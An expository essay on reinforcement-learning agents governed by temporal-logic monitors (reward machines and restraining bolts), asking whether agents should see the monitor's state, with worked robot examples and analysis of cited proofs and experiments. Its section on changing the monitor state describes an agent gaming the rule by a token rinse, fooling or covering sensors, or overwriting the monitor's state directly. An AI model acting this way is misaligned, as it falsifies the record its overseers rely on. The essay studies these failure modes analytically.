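# Should a learning agent see the state of the monitor that enforces its rules?

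## Rules that depend on the past, and the automaton that tracks them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Some rules for the agent concern only the present, such as not driving into a wall, while others depend on what has already happened. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, mention a robot that may enter restricted areas only after getting permission. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot that must make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

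To enforce a rule that depends on the past, designers usually use a monitor, a small automaton that reads events from the world, tracks how far the agent has met or broken the rule, and issues rewards or penalties. The automaton's current state, called the monitor state, summarises everything in the past that matters to the rule.

The designer can add the monitor's state to the agent's input, which makes the agent informed, or withhold it, which leaves the agent uninformed. It is not obvious which is better. An uninformed agent will have trouble meeting an obligation if it cannot tell whether the obligation applies, but an informed agent may find it easier to game the monitor.

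### Rewards that depend on history

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states the world can be in, a set A of actions, a transition function Tr that gives the probability Tr(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R. A policy assigns an action to each state. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards the agent receives by following it. These rewards are usually discounted, which means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts for 7.29. The agent tries to learn a policy with the highest value.

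A decision process is Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Most standard solution methods rely on this property, which guarantees that some optimal policy looks only at the current state. The property fails for the rules above, because whether entering the restricted area deserves a penalty depends on whether permission came first, and the state "robot at the door" does not include that information. A reward that depends on the history in this way is called a non-Markovian reward. It can't be written as a simple table, because there are infinitely many possible histories.

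The running example is a delivery robot that carries supplies from a depot to a kitchen. It reaches the corridor outside the kitchen either directly or through a chemical store, depending on which doors are open that day. A washroom opens off the corridor, and a robot that has crossed the chemical store must wash before it enters the kitchen. The robot receives a reward of 10 for delivery, and penalties of 4 for washing and 30 for breaking the rule. It does not turn back towards the depot, a run ends when it enters the kitchen, and runs are short enough to ignore discounting (γ = 1).

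The robot is in the same corridor either way, but going straight in is worth 10 if it came directly and 10 − 30 = −20 if it came through the store. Washing first is worth 6 in both cases.

### From a rule to an automaton

For a machine to track the rule, it must be written in a language with an exact meaning. A common choice is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. A trace is a sequence of steps, each with a list of the facts true at that step. These facts come from an event detector (papers call it the labelling function), a function that turns the world's state into true-or-false statements for the monitor to read. The robot needs three of these statements, *store*, *wash* and *kitchen*, and at most one is true at any step.

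LTLf adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Next φ" holds if there is a next step and φ holds there. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ is true at some step from now on and φ is true at every step before that. The rest are abbreviations: "eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ". The robot's rule comes out as

always ( store → ( (not kitchen until wash) or always not kitchen ) )

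The last clause is needed because "until" requires the wash to happen eventually, and a robot that never returns to the kitchen doesn't need a wash.

Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. It has a finite set Q of states, a starting state, a transition function δ that takes the current state and the current facts to the next state, and a set of accepting states. One way to construct it, which Brafman and colleagues call progression, is to rewrite the formula after every step into whatever the remaining steps must still satisfy. For the robot, the formula at the start is the rule itself, and an uneventful step, a wash or a visit to the kitchen leaves it unchanged. A step in the chemical store adds the requirement that the robot stay out of the kitchen until it has washed. A wash removes that requirement. If the robot enters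 the kitchen before washing, the result is a formula that no later steps can satisfy. Progression produces no other formulas, so three states are enough: clean, contaminated and violated.

It remains to attach the penalty. In the table each entry gives the next monitor state and the monitor's payment.

| Monitor state | No relevant event | Crosses store | Washes | Enters kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
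| clean | clean, 0 | contaminated, 0 | clean, 0 | clean, 0 |
| contaminated | contaminated, 0 | contaminated, 0 | clean, 0 | violated, −30 |
| violated | violated, 0 | violated, 0 | violated, 0 | violated, 0 |

The 10 for delivery and the 4 for washing are missing because they come from the world's own reward function and apply in every monitor state. An automaton that outputs rewards as it moves, as this one does, is called a reward machine when it is meant to specify a task to a learner.

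Attaching the penalty of 30 to the move into violated, rather than to the state itself, affects how often the agent receives it. In the scheme of Brafman and colleagues, the agent receives a formula's reward at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. A penalty attached to "the robot has broken the rule" would therefore recur at every later step. The designer could instead write a formula that is true only at the step of the breach, but its automaton needs a fourth state to separate "just now" from "earlier". Attaching the penalty to the transition avoids both problems. However, if runs continued after the first delivery, a robot that had already received the penalty could carry chemicals into the kitchen from then on without another one (see the bottom row).

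The robot has complied with the rule so far in both the clean and contaminated states. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, uses the term "temporarily true" for a rule in this position: the run could stop there without a breach, but some continuation would cause one. In the violated state, the rule is "permanently false". A robot that knew only whether it had kept the rule so far would therefore not know whether to wash. The monitor state also distinguishes clean from contaminated, which determines what the robot can do next without a breach.

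Monitors can also give the agent steady partial credit, so it doesn't have to wait for one verdict on the whole rule. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) build such monitors from a quantitative version of LTLf. Their method needs only an event detector from the environment.

### Putting the monitor into the decision problem

The monitor makes the reward depend on the present again, provided that "the present" includes the monitor state. The product MDP carries this out. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a world state and a monitor state. The actions stay the same. When the agent acts, the world moves as it always did, the event detector L reads off the facts at the new world state, and the automaton takes its one possible step:

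Tr′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = Tr(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

R′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = R(s, a, s′) + r(q, L(s′))

Here r is the monitor's reward from the table. If the agent enters the kitchen from (corridor, contaminated), the detector reports *kitchen*, and the table gives the new monitor state, violated, and a reward of −30. The world's reward adds 10, for a total of −20. From (corridor, clean), the same action leads to (kitchen, clean) and earns 10. Five locations and three monitor states make fifteen pairs, but only seven can occur. For example, (store, clean) is impossible because being in the store ends the clean state.

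That one can always do this, and lose nothing by it, is an old result. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, gave an algorithm that takes a decision process with history-dependent rewards, written in a temporal logic of the past, and constructs an equivalent MDP. Thiébaux and colleagues spell out what "equivalent" requires. There must be a map from the states of the new MDP back to the old world states (for the product, simply delete q) under which:

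- the starting states correspond and the same actions are available;
- for every possible move from one world state to another, each copy of the first has exactly one matching move, with the same probabilities;
- corresponding sequences earn the same reward at every step.

Their smallest example is a world with two states, where the agent is rewarded only the first time it reaches a particular one of them. The only history that matters is whether the agent has already reached that state, so the equivalent MDP needs one extra bit and has four states.

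Brafman and colleagues proved that the product satisfies these conditions for LTLf and for LDLf, a more expressive logic. The conditions hold because the automaton is deterministic, so each path through the world produces exactly one sequence of monitor states, and probabilities and rewards carry over unchanged. By a theorem they credit to Bacchus and colleagues, an optimal policy for the product is therefore also optimal for the original problem. The agent can use that policy in the original problem by running the automaton on the history so far and looking up the action for the current pair of world state and monitor state.

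Therefore, no policy, even one with a perfect memory of the past, can do better than an informed agent's best policy based only on the current world state and monitor state. For the robot, the monitor state is one of three words, and it replaces the whole history.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full world state, including the facts the monitor reads. It therefore does not cover a restraining bolt, which is a monitor that reads features the agent lacks and passes the agent extra rewards and the monitor's automaton state. That case needs a separate argument. The theorem also does not imply that an agent that cannot see the monitor state must do badly, because an agent with memory that can observe the same events as the monitor can in principle track the state itself.

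### How large the monitor can get

Some rules need far more than three states. The translation from LTLf usually passes through a nondeterministic automaton, one that can be in several states at once, and this may be exponentially larger than the formula. Making it deterministic can add a second exponential increase. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues give a family of rules that do produce this doubly exponential growth. In these rules, the agent performs sequences of n actions, and on a command it must repeat one that it has performed before. The formula grows only with the square of n, but the monitor has to record which set of sequences has occurred. With two actions and n = 5, there are 32 sequences and more than four billion sets of them.

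More ordinary rules can also need large automata. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that a reward for something that was true exactly k steps ago requires k bits of memory, which means 1,024 monitor states for k = 10. Combining rules multiplies their states, so three rules with three states each make 27 combinations. Brafman and colleagues show that if each automaton is already as small as possible, their combination is too, provided the designer wants to know which rule each reward came from. A designer who cares only about the total reward can merge the rules into one automaton and minimise it. In the most extreme example that De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues construct, merging reduces the number of states from the order of n! to the order of n. The merged monitor is harder to read, however, because its states no longer show which rule is at issue.

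In practice the worst case seems to be rare. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) reports on 1,145 benchmark problems, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas, with a limit of 300 seconds. Only 30 ran out of time while the software was still translating formulas into automata. These are competition problems, but safety rules for robots are, if anything, likely to be simpler.

For very large formulas, a monitor can also rewrite the formula at each step instead of building the automaton. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) compares the two approaches on two benchmark sets. The automaton was generally faster in both, but in the set with larger formulas, whose average size was 5,000, rewriting did better above a size of about 1,000. A monitor that works by rewriting still has a current state, but it has no finished transition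 table that the designer could give to the agent or to an inspector.

### How much of the monitor the agent sees

"Showing the agent the monitor" can mean any of four levels of disclosure, each of which includes the ones before it.

1. Rewards only. In the corridor, the robot's input is "corridor", whichever way it came.
2. The monitor state as a bare symbol. The input becomes "corridor, q1". Nothing in it indicates that q1 stands for contaminated or that a wash would change it. The robot has to find that out by trying.
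3. The symbol and the automaton's transition table. The robot can now look up that *wash* leads from q1 back to q0 and that *kitchen* costs 30. It still has to discover which of its own movements the detector counts as a wash.
4. The detected events as well. After every step the robot also receives what the monitor received, for example *wash*.

An informed agent here means one at level two or above. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent at level two. The agent sees the automaton's state and the rewards, but not the facts behind them or the transition function, so it cannot predict what an action will do to the monitor until it has tried it. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, describes an agent in the same position. It cannot look ahead in the machine, but when it happens to pick up the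 mail, it learns that a step of the task is complete.

The same slides also describe a faster learning method that needs level four. After each real step, the method uses the table to work out which monitor state and reward the detected event would have produced from every other monitor state. A robot that washes while clean therefore also learns what washing does for a contaminated robot. The learned policy, however, takes only the world state and the monitor state as input, so the finished agent has level two even though its training used level four. Any claim about the effects of "seeing the monitor" therefore has to specify whether it means in training or in use.

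The levels also describe only what the designer gives the agent, not what the agent can work out. A robot with a memory and a working sense of location may be able to infer that it has just crossed the chemical store, in which case withholding the symbol hides little from it.

### Three ways to change the monitor state

A robot standing in the corridor earns 30 more for entering the kitchen if the monitor state is clean than if it is contaminated. It therefore gains from any way of getting from contaminated to clean that reduces its reward by less than 30. This incentive is deliberate, because the penalty works by giving the agent a reason to change the monitor state. Whether the agent does anything wrong depends on how it changes that state, since acting to change it is not wrong in itself.

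The robot can follow the rule by running a full wash. The wash removes the residue from its wheels, and the monitor moves to its clean state.

The robot can also satisfy the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Suppose the rule counts any wash cycle, however short, and the robot learns to run a one-second rinse that carries a penalty of 1 instead of 4. The detector correctly registers a wash, so the robot satisfies the rule as written, but the chemicals still end up in the kitchen. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues recommend temporal logic partly as a defence against reward hacking, the tendency of badly specified rewards to produce unwanted behaviour, because it gives the designer finer control over what earns a reward. This helps prevent mistakes in translating an intention into numbers. It doesn't prevent the one-second rinse, because the formula correctly expresses the designer's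 rule, and that rule sets no minimum length for a wash.

Finally, the robot can exploit or alter what the monitor records. It might roll past the washroom sensor in a way that registers as a wash, or cover the sensor in the chemical store so that the monitor stays in the clean state. If it can reach the computer that runs the monitor, it might overwrite the state directly.

Only the last two kinds of conduct count as steering, which means acting to change the monitor state in a way that does not serve the rule's purpose. The short rinse leaves a true record, and the fault lies in the rule, while tricking the washroom sensor leaves a false record. This distinction holds only if the event is defined independently of the sensor. If the designer defines a wash as whatever makes the washroom sensor fire, then setting off the sensor *is* a wash, and tampering becomes compliance with a badly worded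 rule. Nobody can tell from the monitor's log which of these took place, since a thorough wash, a one-second rinse and a false reading all appear there as the same move from contaminated to clean.

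## The restraining bolt, which shows its state but not its inputs

The product construction assumes that the agent can see everything the monitor reads. A real robot often can't, because its makers chose its sensors for its own job and someone else wrote the rule. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case. The version published in 2019 calls the monitor a restraining bolt, after the device that owners in *Star Wars* attach to a droid to limit what it does.

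One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position and where the people, drinks and snacks are, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and never to serve alcohol to a minor. To apply the rule, the monitor needs data on each guest's identity, age and what they have already received, none of which the robot perceives.

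### Two sets of features from one world

The agent and the bolt each have their own way of extracting features from the world. The agent's features form its state s. The bolt's features form a list ℓ of facts that are true or false, such as "this guest is a minor". For simplicity, the two sets have no feature in common. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action a on the basis of s and the monitor state q.
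2. The world changes, which produces new agent features s′ and new bolt features ℓ′.
3. The automaton moves from q to q′ = δ(q, ℓ′).
4. The agent receives s′, q′, its ordinary reward and the bolt's reward.

The agent never receives the list ℓ′. The bolt needs no model of the world or of how the agent works, only the order of magnitude of the agent's ordinary rewards, so that its own rewards are on a suitable scale.

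This separation lets a robot use fewer features, so it can have cheaper sensors and has fewer states to explore. It also lets designers put the same bolt on different agents, or different bolts on the same agent, because the agent never has to evaluate the formula itself. Nobody has to write down how the two sets of features relate, because they are already linked through the world in which the agent acts.

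### Why the bolt sends its state

De Giacomo and colleagues have the bolt send the monitor state as well as rewards, because with rewards alone the agent could not act differently at different stages of the rule. A party robot at a guest's table observes the same features whether or not the guest already has a drink, yet the rule requires it to bring a drink if the guest has none and forbids it if the guest has one. The monitor state lets the robot distinguish the two situations. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short summary of the work, describes the addition as a single extra variable, for instance an integer, that can accommodate any bolt.

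The monitor state depends on facts that the agent has never observed, so in general the agent cannot reconstruct it from a record of its own features, however long. The 2018 preprint treats the state as memory that the agent could have kept for itself. It poses the problem for policies that use only the history of the agent's features, then solves it with a different class of policies that also use the monitor state. The published version corrects this by including the monitor state among the policy's inputs from the start.

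*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses the opposite arrangement. Its agent sees every symbol the automaton reads but not the automaton's state, which it could compute with enough memory. The bolt's agent gets the state without the inputs, so it receives some information about the world that it could not have obtained with its own sensors, in whatever form the rule needs.

### The reduction to ordinary learning

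The central theorem, proved in three steps, is that the agent can learn an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (q, s), as though these were the states of an MDP.

The first step combines the two sets of features. The state of the combined process is (s, ℓ), and its transition function

Tr : S × L × A → Prob(S × L)

gives the probability of every next pair (s′, ℓ′), where L is the set of possible lists ℓ. The result is a decision process with history-dependent rewards, except that the agent's policy may not use ℓ.

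The second step is the product construction, which turns the states into triples (q, s, ℓ). A policy that ignores ℓ must choose the same action in (q, s, ℓ₁) and (q, s, ℓ₂). This restriction may rule out policies that would get more reward, as acknowledged in the preprint.

The third step removes ℓ from the state by averaging over it, which leaves (q, s). De Giacomo and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the rewards depend only on the new monitor state and the agent's own features, and that q′ can be computed from q and ℓ′ without the old ℓ. They conclude that, for every policy that ignores ℓ, the old ℓ makes no difference to the value:

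v(q, s, ℓ₁) = v(q, s, ℓ₂) for all ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.

This conclusion does not follow. The automaton's move doesn't depend on ℓ once q and ℓ′ are fixed, but ℓ′ is not fixed when the agent acts, and the chance of each possible ℓ′ may depend on ℓ. For example, a guest who is a minor now will still be a minor after the robot hands over a beer. The transition function in the first step allows this dependence because it takes ℓ as an argument.

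To make the step valid, one has to add a condition. For every s, q, a, s′ and q′, the probability

P(s′, q′ | s, q, ℓ, a) = the sum of Tr(s, ℓ, a, s′, ℓ′) over all ℓ′ with δ(q, ℓ′) = q′

must be the same for every ℓ that can occur together with s and q. In words, once the agent's state, the monitor state and the action are fixed, the hidden features must have no further influence on what the agent sees next.

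### A guest whose age the robot cannot see

Suppose the only rule is that minors get no alcohol. In each run, one new guest orders five drinks, and one guest in ten is a minor. Before each serving, the robot returns to the bar to pick up either beer or juice. Serving beer earns 10 and serving juice earns 6, but the bolt subtracts 30 each time a minor gets a beer. The smallest automaton for this penalty has two states, "breach" immediately after a minor gets a beer and "clear" at all other times.

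The robot's input at the bar is (clear, bar), whoever the guest is. The next beer is worth 10 if the guest is an adult and 10 − 30 = −20 if the guest is a minor. The hidden feature therefore changes the value, and the equality in the proof fails.

The theorem fails too, as the totals for a run show.

| Policy | Adult guest | Minor guest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice every time | 30 | 30 | 30 |
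| Beer every time | 50 | −100 | 35 |
| Beer, but only juice after a breach | 50 | 4 | 45.4 |
| Beer for adults, juice for minors | 50 | 30 | 48 |

A robot that looks only at the current pair can earn at most 35, even if it chooses its drinks at random. The third policy earns 45.4 by using the first beer as a test and remembering whether the monitor reported a breach. The published definition of the problem allows this policy because it uses only monitor states and features the robot has received. According to the theorem, the best policy based on the current pair should earn at least as much.

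The outcome changes if a different guest, drawn at random, comes for every drink. Experience with earlier guests then doesn't help the robot with the next one, a beer is worth 7 on average every time, and remembering past monitor states can't improve on a policy that uses only the current pair. The theorem's conclusion holds here, although the equality in its proof is still false. So the condition above is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The theorem requires only that, once the agent knows the current pair and its action, its earlier inputs and actions add nothing to its prediction of the next pair.

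Even then, the optimal policy breaks the rule. The robot serves beer to everyone, including the one guest in ten who is a minor, because serving everyone beer earns 7 and serving everyone juice earns 6. If the designer raises the penalty above 40, the robot serves juice to everyone, which protects the minors at the adults' expense. No penalty makes it treat the two groups differently. The preprint stated that an optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the rule, but the published version withdraws this claim and does not promise strict compliance even after training.

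### Knowing where one stands and knowing what will change it

The monitor state shows the agent its current position under the rule, but not the facts that will determine the monitor's next state. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can learn to predict that next state from what it observes.

The delivery robot can learn how a visit to the washroom affects the monitor, because the effect is the same every time. The party robot can serve ten thousand beers and learn only that about one in ten brings a penalty. Further training makes that estimate more accurate, but it doesn't help the robot decide whom to serve.

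An agent can therefore see the monitor's full state and still be unable to comply. The designer can fix this by giving the agent another sensor or making the monitor's state more detailed, but not by adding training or increasing the penalty.

### The missing condition in later work

The 2020 summary repeats the theorem without adding a condition. In *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi keep the same kind of joint transition function but let the policy depend on the bolt's features as well as the agent's. This avoids the difficulty, but only if the agent can see those features. They also point out that the original design assumes the agent and bolt observe at the same moments. To relax this assumption, they add a clock, an automaton that determines which steps count for the monitor.

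Research on a neighbouring problem does state the needed condition. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) concerns agents that see only part of their environment and use a reward machine as external memory. It defines a reward machine as perfect if

Pr(next observation, reward | whole history) = Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, machine state, action).

With a perfect machine, a policy that is optimal on pairs of observation and machine state is also optimal for the original problem. In that work, the machine reads events that the agent can detect, so the agent's observations also determine the machine's next state. A restraining bolt reads features that the agent lacks, so the prediction must also cover the monitor's next state.

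The paper's main example shows why a machine that gives the right rewards may still be inadequate. An agent moves between three rooms joined by a hallway and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. Three machines of different sizes all give this reward correctly. The simplest keeps no useful memory, so nothing directs an agent that has found the green room empty to the blue one. The largest is perfect, with four states for no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room.

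Like the simplest of these machines, a restraining bolt has an automaton that exists to compute rewards, not to predict the world. De Giacomo and colleagues specify the smallest automaton for each formula, which merges any two states that lead to the same rewards after every sequence of later facts. Under the party rule, "clear, with an adult waiting" and "clear, with a minor waiting" are two such states, so the automaton merges them. An automaton that kept them apart would compute rewards in the same way and let the robot earn 48 instead of 35, but it would in effect pass the guest's age to the robot in the monitor state.

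*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states a closely related requirement, that two histories may be compressed into the same state only if every action has the same distribution of outcomes after both. The party robot's pairs fail this test. A history with an earlier breach and one without can both end in (clear, bar), but the chance of a penalty for the next beer is 100% after one and much lower after the other. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses two automata, a reward machine and a separate transition machine, for environments in which the same observation and action can have different results.

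*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that whether a given machine is perfect also depends on the event detector. The condition depends on the agent's sensors, the event detector, the automaton and the environment together, so no one can establish it by inspecting the rule or its automaton alone. The bolt is attractive partly because the agent can learn without a description of how its features relate to the bolt's, but a designer needs at least part of that description to know whether the theorem applies. De Giacomo and colleagues similarly concede that one must first model how actions affect the bolt's features to check formally that an optimal policy satisfies the rule.

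### The experiments

The experiments covered the arcade game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks; Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a grid and beeps on each; and a simulation of the cocktail party. All times are training times.

| Task | Agent's features | Bolt's features | Rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle moves and fires | positions of paddle and ball, ball's direction | which bricks remain | finish the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
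| Breakout, paddle only moves | as above | as above | as above | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, robot moves in any direction | position | colour of the cell, whether the robot has just beeped | visit two cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, robot has to turn | position and heading | as above | visit all three cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | 1 hour |
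| Cocktail party | robot's pose, locations of people and items | identity, age, items received | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | about 1 minute |

The agents learned to follow the rule in every task. In Sapientino, which has seven colours, they reached the full scores of 14 and 21 correct visits. The party robot completed all four of its deliveries, a drink and a snack for each of two guests. The Sapientino agent also learned ten tasks in a world modelled on Minecraft, with no change to its features or learning algorithm. Each score comes from the best policy found so far in that experiment, run without exploratory moves. Except in the party task, the reported times are limits that De Giacomo and colleagues set long enough for a successful policy to emerge, so they don't measure how quickly the agents learned.

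The agents used a standard algorithm, but the bolt helped them by giving small extra rewards for moves that brought the automaton closer to completing the rule. A run also ended as soon as the rule became impossible to satisfy, so the agents had no experience of continuing after a breach.

The three environments differ in how well they meet the theorem's condition. Sapientino meets it exactly, because the robot's position determines the cell's colour and its last action determines the beep. The robot doesn't perceive colours, but each position always has the same colour, so the robot can learn how visiting that position affects the monitor.

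The robot at the party could not perceive age, which is the difficult case, but the guests sat at fixed, known positions. If the same two people kept their seats from run to run, the robot could learn that alcohol brings no reward at a particular table, without any notion of age. The monitor state also recorded what each guest had received, so nothing relevant remained hidden. The experiment's success is therefore no evidence about a party where guests move around or new ones arrive.

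Breakout is the most informative of the three because it violates the condition and the agents learned anyway. The rule concerns completed columns, so the smallest automaton for it doesn't record individual bricks. When the paddle fires at a column, whether the shot completes it depends on how many bricks are left, and neither the agent's features nor the monitor state contains that number. But the agent hardly needs it, because the best action is probably to keep firing at the leftmost unfinished column whether one brick remains or three. A guest's age, by contrast, changes which drink the robot should bring. In the cookie example, the middle machine, which has three states, is also imperfect but supports an optimal policy. The agent goes to the blue room first and, if there is no cookie there, to the green one, and the machine never records that a cookie is in blue. A hidden feature can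 therefore make the monitor unpredictable without doing much harm, as long as it doesn't affect which action is best.

In all of these experiments, the agent received the monitor's state. De Giacomo and colleagues gave the learning algorithm two integers, one for the agent's features and one for the automaton's state. The results show that an agent can learn such rules without the bolt's features. De Giacomo and colleagues report no run without the automaton's state, so the claim that the agent needs it rests on the argument about stages rather than on an experimental comparison.

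## What an agent loses when the monitor state is hidden

How much an agent loses when the monitor state is hidden depends partly on the penalties and partly on whether it can work out the state.

### A decision problem with part of its state missing

If the designer hides the monitor state q, the world's dynamics and the monitor's rewards stay the same, but the agent observes only the world state s instead of the pair (s, q). The agent's problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP plus a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

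*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) explains this for a product MDP whose automaton state is hidden. The agent observes the world state and whether it has just earned a reward. These observations are noiseless, since each pair of world state and automaton state always produces the same one. The difficulty is that several pairs can produce the same observation, as (corridor, clean) and (corridor, contaminated) do for the delivery robot.

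In a POMDP, the best policy may have to depend on the whole history. If the agent knows how the world works, it can summarise that history in a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the process could be in. The delivery robot can see that it is in the corridor, so its belief there is just the probability that it is contaminated.

### What the delivery robot loses

Suppose the robot's route depends on which doors are open and passes through the chemical store with probability p. The robot has learned p over many runs, but once in the corridor it does not remember how it got there.

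An informed robot goes straight in when it is clean, for 10, and washes first when it is contaminated, for 6. Its average is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × 6 = 10 − 4p.

An uninformed robot has to do the same thing in both cases. Going straight in earns (1 − p) × 10 + p × (−20) = 10 − 30p on average, and washing first always earns 6. Choosing between them at random earns something in between, so the best it can do is

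max(10 − 30p, 6).

| p | Informed | Uninformed | Gap | What the uninformed robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | goes straight in |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 1.3 | goes straight in, breaks the rule in 5% of runs |
| 2/15 | 9.47 | 6 | 3.47 | either |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | washes every time |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | washes every time |

The gap is 26p up to p = 2/15 and 4(1 − p) from there on. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 because the robot then knows the monitor state without being told. In between, seeing the state helps because it changes what the robot does. It helps most at p = 2/15, where the robot's two options are equally good. This point is well below 50% because a breach reduces the reward much more than an unnecessary wash does.

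The gap in reward comes from two different losses. When p is below 2/15, the uninformed robot breaks the rule every time it is contaminated, and when p is above 2/15, it never breaks the rule but washes unnecessarily on every clean run. If the penalty is F instead of 30, the switch comes at p = 4/F. A designer who hides the state can therefore get compliance by raising the penalty, and hiding it lowers average reward by at most 4 per run, the reward lost by washing once. This works because washing is safe in both monitor states, whereas the party robot, which must bring each guest exactly one drink, has no action that is safe in every state.

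The calculation treats "wash, then go in" as a single choice, which assumes that the robot remembers having just washed. A robot with no memory would return from the washroom to the same corridor and wash again, so its best policy would be to choose at random each time. At p = 0.5, it should go in with a probability of about 52%, which gives an average of about −1.5, compared with 6 in the table. Much of the monitor state's value to this robot would come from showing that the monitor had registered the wash.

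### When memory can replace the monitor state

Whether memory can make up the loss depends on whether the agent sees the events. If it observes everything the event detector reads, it can in principle track the monitor state itself. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) accordingly treats giving the agent the automaton's state as equivalent to giving it the automaton so that it can update the state itself. An agent that doesn't know the automaton has to learn what to remember, but its observations still contain the information it needs. The delivery robot needs to remember only whether it has crossed the store since its last wash. With that one bit, it earns 10 − 4p, the same as the informed robot.

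If only the monitor sees the events, the agent can't work out the monitor's state from memory alone and has to rely on clues correlated with the events. Suppose the robot can't detect the store, but can infer from the length of its trip, correctly nine times out of ten, whether it came that way. At p = 0.5, it should wash after a long trip and go straight in after a short one. After a short trip it is contaminated with probability 0.1, so going in is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and its average over all trips is 6.5. The clue recovers only a quarter of the gap of 2. If the clue were right less than about 87% of the time, it wouldn't help at all, because the robot would do best to wash after every trip.

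The clue also makes the robot less compliant. Without it, the robot washes every time and never breaks the rule, but with the clue it breaks the rule in 5% of runs. More information always lets an agent earn at least as much reward, but partial information can lead it to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Rewards can also help an agent infer the monitor's state. *Learning Reward Machines* points out that, strictly speaking, an agent's history includes the rewards it has received. The party robot that switched to juice after the first breach would do just as well without seeing the bolt's state, because it can infer from the penalty that the guest is a minor. This works only if the robot can use past rewards when it chooses an action. Many designs use rewards only to adjust the policy during training, and a finished agent may receive none.

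The board game Battleship shows how much memory can recover in each case. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the game that differ in what the player sees. In the first, the player learns only whether its last shot hit. The second, called "perfect memory", adds a grid of all earlier hits and misses, and the third also shows where the ships are. A player with a good memory can reconstruct the grid in the second version, but memory can't reveal ships the player hasn't found. Similarly, an agent that sees the monitor's events can use memory to match an agent that sees the monitor's state. An agent that doesn't see those events can at best match one with a perfect record of the same clues.

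### How agents rebuild a hidden state

The most common substitute is a recurrent neural network. At every step, it computes a new list of numbers from the old list and the new observation, and the policy takes the new list as input. The designer doesn't need a description of the rule or an event detector, but the network has to learn during training what to store.

In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent a limited set of internal states. They train the rule for updating these states together with the policy, using only reward. On five history-dependent tasks, this approach did better than methods that train the internal state to predict observations. They prove that training settles, but possibly on a policy that more memory or a different starting point would have improved.

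An agent can also try to learn an automaton. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, in *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a reward machine, and *Learning Reward Machines* is the longer account of the same work. The method runs as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for 200,000 steps, and an event detector turns each step into a list of facts.
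2. A search program looks for a machine with at most ten states that narrows down, as far as possible, which facts can come next.
3. The agent learns a policy on pairs of observation and machine state.
4. If the agent observes something that the machine rules out, the program searches again. If it finds a better machine, the agent starts its policy afresh.

The researchers tested this in three small worlds where the agent sees only the room it is in. One was the cookie world described earlier. In another, a symbol in one room told the agent which symbol to visit elsewhere, and in the third, the agent had to find two keys and open two doors to reach a coffee machine. With learned machines, agents became optimal in the cookie world and nearly optimal in the symbol world. Three standard methods with recurrent networks made little progress in any of the three worlds, even though they also received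 the detected facts and were judged by their best of 30 runs, while the new method was judged by its median. A fourth method also failed, although it received the last ten observations, which were enough to summarise the history perfectly. An agent may therefore not learn to reconstruct a state even when it has all the information it needs.

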